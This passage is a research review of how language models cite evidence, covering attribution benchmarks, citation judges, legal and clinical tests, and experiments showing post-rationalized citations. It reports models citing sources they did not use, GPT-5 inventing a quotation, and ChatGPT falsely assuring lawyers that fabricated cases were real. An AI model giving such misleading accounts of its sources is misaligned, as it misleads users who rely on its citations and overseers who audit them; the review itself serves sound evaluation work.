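In an ablation test, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of a structured prompt to find out what each contributed. When they removed the instructions about evidence, the evidence and faithfulness scores fell most. Removing the fixed layout and the step-by-step instruction mainly affected the structure score. Without the limits on scope, models made more unsupported assumptions, especially about patterns in the numbers.

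This part of the study bears most directly on traceability because it separates asking for evidence from asking for a layout. But the paper gives no figures for it, so readers can't tell whether the evidence instructions account for most of the improvement or only slightly more than the others. Separate results for the three prompt types would have served the same purpose, but the tables only compare prompts with and without the framework. They don't show how an evidence-locked prompt performs on its own.

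Zhou and colleagues offer another argument that the instructions matter rather than the wording. The framework raised evidence scores both with their own prompts and with ChatGPT's. For the larger models, however, who wrote the prompt affected these scores at least as much as the framework did.

| Model | Researchers' prompt, unstructured | Researchers' prompt, structured | ChatGPT's prompt, unstructured | ChatGPT's prompt, structured |
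|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

In every row, ChatGPT's unstructured prompt did better than the researchers' structured one. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so the reason is unclear. ChatGPT may have included a request for evidence, or some order of steps, in a prompt that was supposed to have neither. If so, the unstructured condition was partly structured, and the comparison understates the instructions' effect. Alternatively, clear wording may achieve much of what the framework does.

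### Ratings by people who had read the evidence first

Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, used raters who were better placed to judge the evidence. They asked Llama3-8B to identify the main frame of news articles about migration, meaning the angle an article takes on its subject, such as economics or security. The model had to choose from 14 frames and justify its choice in a fixed series of steps.

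They fixed the steps because the simpler "let's think step by step" produced wordy responses that varied in form, mixing summaries, discussion of frames and final choices in different ways. This is a good argument for structure in general. Someone who has to audit several hundred explanations saves a lot of time if the evidence is always in the same place, regardless of how anyone rates the explanations' quality.

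Ten annotators then read ten articles. Before they saw the model's reasoning, they chose a frame themselves and highlighted the passages that supported it, so they had their own evidence to compare with the model's. On average, they rated the reasoning 4.1 out of 5 for being logical. The explanations they rated came from the structured prompt, so the score doesn't measure what the structure added.

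The annotators often found the model's argument sensible even when it had chosen a different frame. This can be useful with news frames, since an article may fit two frames and the reader may have missed one. But when a traffic record has only one correct label, a sensible argument for the wrong label could mislead the reader. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues also warn that the model's reasoning can subtly influence people's judgement, so readers may find an explanation convincing without having checked it.

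*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) compares the quality of evidence that different prompting strategies produce. The models generated explanations of why a message in the chat program Zulip was related to a software project's goal or to a reported issue. The study scores each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for evidence grounding. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning steps, improved the explanations about goals for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek reached 4.33 for evidence grounding with it. For issues, the best explanations came from ChatGPT with a plain zero-shot prompt, which scored 4.34.

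### A template that made explanations less accurate

More structure can also do harm. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, had language models explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use to a user without technical knowledge. A separate program made the forecasts. The language models received each forecast, the program's past error rates and the values of features such as consumption in previous weeks. In some conditions they also received figures from SHAP or LIME, two standard methods for estimating how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down.

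The study combined four forecasting programs, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1) and eight prompting strategies. With three test weeks, this produced 660 explanations. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored the explanations, with no human scorers, and the study averaged their scores for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

Accuracy here means the accuracy of the explanation, not of the forecast. A score of 5 means that the explanation represents all the supplied numbers, feature names and relationships correctly, and a score of 1 means major inventions or misrepresentations. The instructions told the judges not to penalise an explanation for leaving out information that the language model had never received. The scoring method, G-Eval, weights each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

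Score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

A judge that assigns 70% to a score of 5 and 30% to a score of 4 gives 4.7. The judges also separately ranked all eight strategies on 60 matched sets of explanations.

| Strategy | What it adds to the basic prompt | Accuracy | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Grading, self-criticism and revision, up to six rounds | 4.74 | 3.41 |
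| Self-consistency | Seven drafts, merged into one | 4.72 | 2.86 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | "Think step-by-step" | 4.71 | 3.71 |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 4.70 | 3.92 |
| Role | The persona of a data scientist and teacher | 4.58 | 4.14 |
| Few-shot | Four worked examples | 4.33 | 5.86 |
| Meta-prompt | A six-step template | 4.22 | 6.07 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Worked examples and "Think step-by-step" | 4.13 | 6.02 |

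The plain prompt scored 0.57 points higher on accuracy than few-shot chain-of-thought, a large and statistically significant difference. It also scored 0.48 points higher than the six-step template, the strategy closest to a fixed layout.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting hurts explanations, but their results support this only for the version with worked examples. Adding "Think step-by-step" alone left accuracy unchanged. This prompt averaged lower than the plain one over all four criteria (4.17 against 4.35), but DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model overall, was left out of the chain-of-thought runs because it reasons step by step by default. The other two models averaged 4.29 and 3.90 across all strategies, or about 4.10 together, so 4.17 is slightly above their average. The rankings avoid this imbalance because only those two models have explanations under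 all eight strategies, and the step-by-step prompt ranked slightly ahead of the plain one.

The study doesn't test why the examples and the template lowered accuracy. One of the worked examples explains a sales forecast for a supermarket chain in Madrid, and the models may have carried over patterns from it that didn't fit a household's electricity use. The template requires the model to cover possible biases in the data and any parameter that affects performance. The input for most of the forecasts contained little about either, so the model had to write little for a step or make something up. The framework from Turku combines its layout with a ban on going beyond the data. That may be why structure helped in that case but lowered accuracy in this one, although the tasks and the judges differ too much to be sure.

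The effect also depended heavily on the language model. The interaction between strategy and model explained about 28% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 14% for strategy alone, so a prompt that works well with one model may not work as well with another.

One of the model judges, DeepSeek-R1, scored explanations that it had written, and averaging its scores with GPT-4's only reduces any favouritism. Reflexion's accuracy was high partly because the strategy had GPT-4o grade each draft for accuracy and sent weak drafts back for revision, so it had already selected for something very close to what the judges scored. The same overlap between prompt and measure weakens the results from Turku.

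Explanations scored 4.53 for accuracy when the language model was given SHAP figures, 4.57 with LIME figures and 4.49 with neither, and the differences aren't statistically significant. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to trace evidence, because without those figures the model had no direct information about what had driven the forecast. It could still report last week's consumption correctly, call it the main reason, and receive a high score. The accuracy score mainly rewards correct copying from the input, which a program can check without a judge when the copied item is a number in a table or a quoted sentence.

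## The case for citations a reader can check

Some people hold that an analysis is traceable only if a reader can check every claim against the cited material. What happened inside the model doesn't matter to them.

People already hold one another to this standard. When a historian cites a letter in a footnote, other historians can look it up to check the claim, and nobody asks whether the historian found the letter before or after forming the opinion.

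### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard its usual name, "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the source. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out meets the standard because a reader can work out his age from those dates, even though the paragraph doesn't mention it.

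A reader can't check a statement like "He was 25 years old" against its source without knowing who "he" is and which year is in question. Annotators therefore decided whether they could interpret each statement in context before comparing it with the source. With training, they reached moderate to high agreement.

Some statements are hard to check because they depend on what the reader already knows. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy.

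The test deliberately does not assess whether a statement is true. If Wikipedia had Harrison's birth date wrong, the statement about his age would still pass. Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate question. A reader who doubts the statement at least knows which document to check.

### Citation recall and precision

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates the test in a benchmark called ALCE. A model answers questions using passages of about 100 words and cites passages after each sentence. An entailment model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, replaces the annotator. It returns φ(p, s) = 1 if passage p implies statement s, and 0 if not.

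Citation recall measures whether the citations support the text. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, imply it. Citation precision measures whether the citations are relevant. A citation c scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

φ(c, s) = 0, and φ(the sentence's other citations, s) = 1

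In words, the passage doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the sentence doesn't need it.

Suppose a model has to report on a website failure and receives four invented passages.

| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| A, incident log | The website stopped responding at 02:10 on 3 March and recovered at 04:40. |
| B, traffic report | On 3 March, 2,300 addresses contacted the server. |
| C, staff memo | The company moved to a larger office in February. |
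| D, hosting contract | The provider owes a credit for any failure longer than two hours. |

Its three-sentence answer scores as follows.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website was down for two and a half hours on 3 March. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| The provider therefore owes the company a credit. | A, C, D | 1 | A: 1, C: 0, D: 1 |
| A competitor organised the attack. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

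Citation recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The second sentence needs both A and D, so neither is irrelevant, even though neither is sufficient alone. The sentence doesn't need C. Passage B covers the right event but not who was behind it.

These definitions handle partial support badly. If the staff memo were replaced with an email confirming that the website was down for "over an hour", the email would support part of the second sentence. But A and D are sufficient without it, so it would get the same 0 as the office move. Gao and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

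The benchmark also showed that an answer's correctness is a poor guide to the quality of its citations. When ChatGPT had passages to work from on one set of ambiguous factual questions, its answers contained 40.4% of the expected short answers, and its citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, its answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

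A system can also get a nearly perfect citation score by copying a passage and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore score fluency and correctness as well, which exposes the copying.

### Automatic judges of support

Many evaluators now use a general language model to judge citations. They give it the claim and the source text, and ask for a verdict and a short reason. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

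Leung and colleagues compared eight such judges with human-reviewed labels for 624 citations in one long report, after inserting errors into about 60% of its claims. The judges rejected roughly 86% of even the subtlest altered claims and almost all of those that reversed the source's meaning. Their main fault was rejecting good citations, at rates from 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 47% (GPT-OSS-120B). Those rates are based on only about 115 citations, because the report was designed to contain few supported claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in overall scores for factual support were too small to separate any judge from the rest.

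The same text can look better or worse depending on how strict the judge is. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five automatic judges check the same answers about scientific literature. ("Faithfulness" here means whether the cited source supports the claim, not whether the model used the source.) The most lenient judge found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found up to 18%. The table shows how the five judges performed on 208 human-labeled claims.

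| Judge | Good citations accepted | Bad citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues infer that the higher rates mostly reflect good citations that strict judges wrongly rejected. That is plausible, but the figures in the table can't apply directly to the scientific answers. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected three-quarters of the good citations there, it would have flagged far more than 18%.

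The judges also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, another judge accepted 60–80% of the citations that any one judge flagged. Readers can therefore learn very little from an organisation's report of "4% unsupported citations" unless it names the judge.

One remedy is to set the judge's threshold using human labels. The judge gives each citation a score for how likely it is to be supported. Goo and colleagues take n citations that people have labelled unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the one in position

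k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled examples and α = 0.10, k is 90. Flagging everything up to the 90th score will catch at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, whatever the quality of the judge. A poor judge just flags more good citations along with them.

The guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set a 90% threshold using easy examples, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. That threshold caught only 37% of harder, human-labelled examples, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

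A judge's findings also depend on what it gets to read. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assess the risk that flaws in each of 97 clinical trials had biased its results (*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*). GPT-5's overall verdicts all matched those of human reviewers once the study reduced them to two categories, but a judge found support in the trial reports for only about 63% of those verdicts. The judge saw just five extracts per question, and the support rate was lower still when it saw one or three. Some "unsupported" answers may therefore have had support elsewhere in the report. Others may concern details that the report leaves out, and an extract can't show that something is missing.

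### The right case and the wrong page

Lawyers particularly need this kind of checking. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A database search can catch invented cases, but not a real case that fails to support the lawyer's point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can catch real cases that don't support the point they are cited for.

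Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, assumed they were correct, and altered some of them. The alteration that was easiest to detect replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. The hardest kept the case and changed only the page number. Verma then gave fourteen model configurations the lawyer's or court's passage with the text of the cited page, and had them classify whether the page supported the point.

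The models caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. One citation used a decision about a Trump casino to support the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that isn't on that page.

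In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation described an explicit statement that wasn't on the page. A lawyer who read the explanation without opening the case would probably have found it convincing. Most of the altered citations accompanied a quotation from the case. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of the errors it missed.

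Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, instructing the judge to look for quoted words on the page, to check the specific point, not just the topic, and to avoid the phrase "expressly states" unless the page contained the words or a close paraphrase. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The results for four configurations on court opinions show what changed.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
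|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 → 66.2% | 11.2 → 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8 → 73.2% | 13.1 → 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5% | 4.1 → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 → 77.9% | 11.9 → 36.4% |

Both figures rose for all fourteen configurations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical in general, not more selective. This describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well but is too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the errors and wrongly flagged only one point more of the valid citations.

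The trade-off between catching errors and wrongly flagging valid citations depends on how rare errors are. Suppose an opinion contains 100 citations, five of which have the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 with the original prompt would catch three of the five errors and wrongly flag about 12 of the 95 valid citations. With the stricter prompt, it would wrongly flag about 18 or 19 and, on average, catch less than one more error.

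Three legal analysts agreed with the labels in 84–88% of a small sample, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of the law.

### From a claim to full support

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, looked for the point where evidence is lost. They wanted each claim in an answer to have a short quotation beside it, so that a busy clinician could check it without opening a guideline.

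GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions based on 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, it wrote one request for a fact, one question about an individual patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient. Every answering model received the same guideline sections. The prompt asked for an answer of two or three sentences, with a section identifier and a short word-for-word quotation after each clinical claim.

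The evaluation follows each sentence that makes a clinical claim through a series of checks.

1. A program checks whether the claim has a citation. A citation normally counts only for the claim just before it.
2. A program looks for the quotation in the cited section. It allows small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the question, the claim and its verified quotations, and decides whether they support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

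The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check. The last column also includes claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Citation | Verbatim quotation | Full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
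| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
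| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims. The other three, all small models, often failed at this step. Claude Haiku 4.5 added summaries without citations, and only 69% of its quotations passed the verbatim check. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, which the strict matching rule penalises. Under a looser rule that lets a citation cover up to five preceding claims, 86% of its claims had a citation.

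A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies, and Claude Opus 5's results are the clearest example. All its quotations passed the verbatim check and 98.0% of its claims had one, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. They almost always supported part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supports the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but gives a clinician no evidence for when to start.

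Claude Opus 5 writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more details to support. But GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length. Its quotations fully supported 81.0% of its cited claims of under 25 words, compared with 59.3% for Claude Opus 5. If Claude Opus 5 had written short, medium and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4, its quotations would have fully supported about 44% of its cited claims instead of 38%. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 77%, so length explains only a small part of the difference.

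Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had received. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search those sections for passages that would fill the gaps, and a program confirmed that each passage existed. With these additions, full support for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The true figure may be lower, since no second judge checked that the new passages completed the support. Even so, the models seem to have made relatively few claims that went beyond the guidelines. They mostly chose quotations that were too narrow.

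The problem was partly the prompt, which had asked for a short passage. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for a passage that supports every point in the claim. Full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotations became about a quarter longer. Comparing these results with the original run slightly overstates the gains, because both models had done unusually badly in that run. They averaged 41.2% and 78.4% over three runs with the original prompt. GPT-4.1-mini got worse under the new instruction, falling from 13.2% to 8.3%. The wording of an evidence requirement can therefore make claims considerably easier to check, but some quotations still didn't fully support their claims.

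All these figures depend on the judge's verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of the same claims without seeing those verdicts. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported, while one upgraded four of the remaining 40 and the other upgraded six. The judge therefore seems slightly too strict. Grok 4.3 was an even stricter judge, finding full support for 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's cited claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. The large difference between the two models appears with both judges, although the percentages vary, as Goo and colleagues would predict.

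The test conditions were favourable because each question came from a guideline subsection that contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a supported claim may still be bad medical advice, for example if the guideline is out of date.

### Checks that can reject an answer

Prompting a model for valid citations doesn't guarantee that it will provide them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that checks each answer and sends faulty ones back. The system helps banks sort money-laundering alerts, most of which are false alarms, into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate to an investigator.

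The system first gathers evidence about the alert, such as transactions, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. The model must return its recommendation in a fixed format, cite identifiers in every paragraph, and list supporting evidence separately from evidence that is contradictory or missing. Without that separate list, a reader could confirm every claim and never learn of evidence against the recommendation.

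Suppose the evidence for an invented alert is as follows.

| Identifier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| T3 | Nine cash deposits in eight days, totalling €84,600 |
| K1 | The customer owns two car washes that take mostly cash |
| P2 | Bank policy: review repeated cash deposits just below €10,000 |

The model recommends escalation because of deposits "totalling €86,400 (T3)" that match "bank policy (P4)". A program called the verifier finds that the total doesn't match T3 and that there is no item P4. It returns both errors to the model, which writes a corrected version citing T3 and P2 in support and K1 as contrary evidence. An investigator still has to decide whether nine such deposits are suspicious for someone who owns car washes, but can do so from accurate figures.

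Torres and colleagues compared a model given only the alert and its transactions, the same approach with retrieved evidence, and the full system, which also runs intervention tests.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to an existing item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose details appear in the cited evidence | 54% | 83% | 88% |
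| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

The largest improvements came with the retrieved evidence, which gave the model something to cite. The experiment can't show how much the verifier contributed, because the methods section describes it as part of every version that used a language model. That description also seems inconsistent with the first column, since a verifier that rejects citations to missing items should have stopped most of the 38% of citations that were invalid. The paper doesn't name the models, and the main dataset is artificial transactions modelled on one bank's records. The results therefore support the whole design better than they support any one part.

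The measure in the second row is also weaker than citation support. It checks whether the names and figures in a sentence appear in the cited evidence, so "the deposits of €84,600 prove money laundering" could pass.

### Supported but unused

None of these checks shows that the model used the evidence it cited. The model might have escalated the alert because of the customer's nationality and then found the deposits to justify it (post-rationalization), and every identifier, figure and quotation would still pass. Torres and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warn of "decorative citations", and added the intervention tests for that reason.

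Defenders of checkable citations can reply that the deposits, like the packet rate in the traffic record, are a sound reason to act whether or not the model used them. This reply is less convincing when the bank has to show that it treats customers equally. If the model escalates foreign customers with nine such deposits and dismisses local customers with the same pattern, each escalation will have a sound citation, and checking the escalations one at a time won't reveal the discrimination.

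## The case that a citation must show which source the model used

Citing evidence that the model didn't use can also cause errors later, even if every citation is accurate today. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends 5 mg of a drug and cites the hospital's guideline, which gives the same dose. If the model took the dose from its training and added the citation afterwards, it may keep recommending 5 mg after the hospital lowers the dose to 2.5 mg. A doctor who had found a hundred earlier citations correct would have had no warning.

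Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as an explanation of where a statement came from. They argue that if a statement came from the model's training, the model should cite itself or leave the citation out. They also point out that checking a claim against a dense legal or medical document takes expertise. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, adds that readers who know which documents the model used can judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. This argument is strongest for readers who can't check the claim themselves.

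Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same. Their experiment tests the second condition.

### What "up to 57%" counts

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. They reasoned that merely containing the phrase does not make a document evidence for the claim, so a citation to that document indicates post-rationalization.

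| Document that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, which were 63–70% of the total.

The 57% is therefore the rate at which Command R+ cited doctored documents in the condition where it did so most often. The paper's abstract describes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, which readers could easily mistake for a claim about Command R+'s ordinary citations. The experiment didn't measure how many of those were unfaithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, and the percentages don't show whether it cited a doctored document instead of the original source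 or alongside it.

### Whether a model can say where its answer came from

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues more generally that a model can't explain how it produced an answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates one like any other text, by predicting what comes next. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer, and Sarkar argues that the model has no access to this information. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

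Before the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed their brief, they asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. It replied that they were and that reputable legal databases contained them.

Sarkar makes an exception for links to web sources, such as those in Microsoft Copilot, and calls them "true explanations" because a reader can verify them independently of the model. That is a good reason to trust a link as support for a claim. But a reader can't tell from the linked page whether the model used it, so as evidence of which source the model used, a citation is no better grounded than any other exoplanation.

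Later research on whether models can report on their own internal states is inconclusive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, apparently using information that an outside observer lacked. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that researchers have overinterpreted the positive results, because a model can produce the same self-report with or without monitoring its own processing. Sarkar's claim that accurate self-explanation is theoretically impossible may be too strong. A model could also cite the right source without any insight into itself, if it tends to cite whatever it has just copied from. Experiments are needed to establish how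 often citations match the source the model used.

### The planting test and its control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with about 7 billion parameters. Their version, called the planting test, has four steps.

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
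2. A program copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences and appends them to a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same prompt.
4. A program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the doctored passage.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

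A citation could also move for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model answers from the same passages without those words. The attributable rate is the difference between the two conditions:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

On Natural Questions, the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, the model cited the doctored passage for 52 of 371 sentences. It cited the passage for none without the planted words, so the rate is 52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%. The zero follows from the design because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so it repeated its original answer.

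The control matters more when the doctored passage is new to the model. In another condition, Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. On HAGRID, another set of questions about Wikipedia, the model cited the new passage for 37 of 433 sentences when it contained the planted words and for 4 when it did not. The attributable rate is 8.5% − 0.9% = 7.6%.

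| Questions | Words added to an uncited passage | Words added to a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The last column is the better evidence that the model matches words, because a passage from another question is very unlikely to be a reasonable source for the claim. An uncited passage may already be one, especially in Natural Questions, where all five passages came from a single document for 37% of the questions.

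Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. Like the 57%, this is how often planting words moved a citation. The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. When Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in random documents, the citation moved in 116 of 1,344 cases (8.6%), close to Khan and Bhuyan's 10.8%. The large gap is for relevant documents that the model hadn't cited. Part of that gap may arise because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a doctored passage had to displace the original source.

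### A high rate that came from selection

In a third condition, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted any citation to that passage in the new answer, the rates ranged from 79% to 90% across the four question sets, which looks like very widespread post-rationalization.

But the test used these passages because the model had already cited them. Without planted words, the model cited them in every case. On Natural Questions, it cited 58 of the 69 doctored passages (84.1%) and all 69 control passages, so the attributable rate is −15.9%. The high raw rate reflected only the choice of passages, and in some reruns the model dropped a citation it had made before.

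Counting only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted removes this problem. The attributable rate is then 13.0% on Natural Questions and 10.6% on RAGTruth. Only RAGTruth has enough questions of this type for a reliable estimate. The same error doesn't explain Wallat and colleagues' 55%, which comes from a similar condition, because they did look for a citation of the particular phrase.

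### Training a model to answer correctly

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train some models to search for information. This training makes outputs that earn a reward more likely, and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the attributable rates for words planted in an uncited passage.

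| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was significantly better than the base model. The only significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. This makes sense because an agent that answers correctly loses no reward for citing the wrong passage.

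The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed an agent that cut the base model's 14% to 10%. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to search in several rounds. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two rates come from partly different questions. The result covers only 7-billion-parameter models built on one base from 2024.

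Developers could reward the use of sources directly. *SelfCite* (2025) scores the citations for a statement by how much the statement depends on the cited sentences:

Reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

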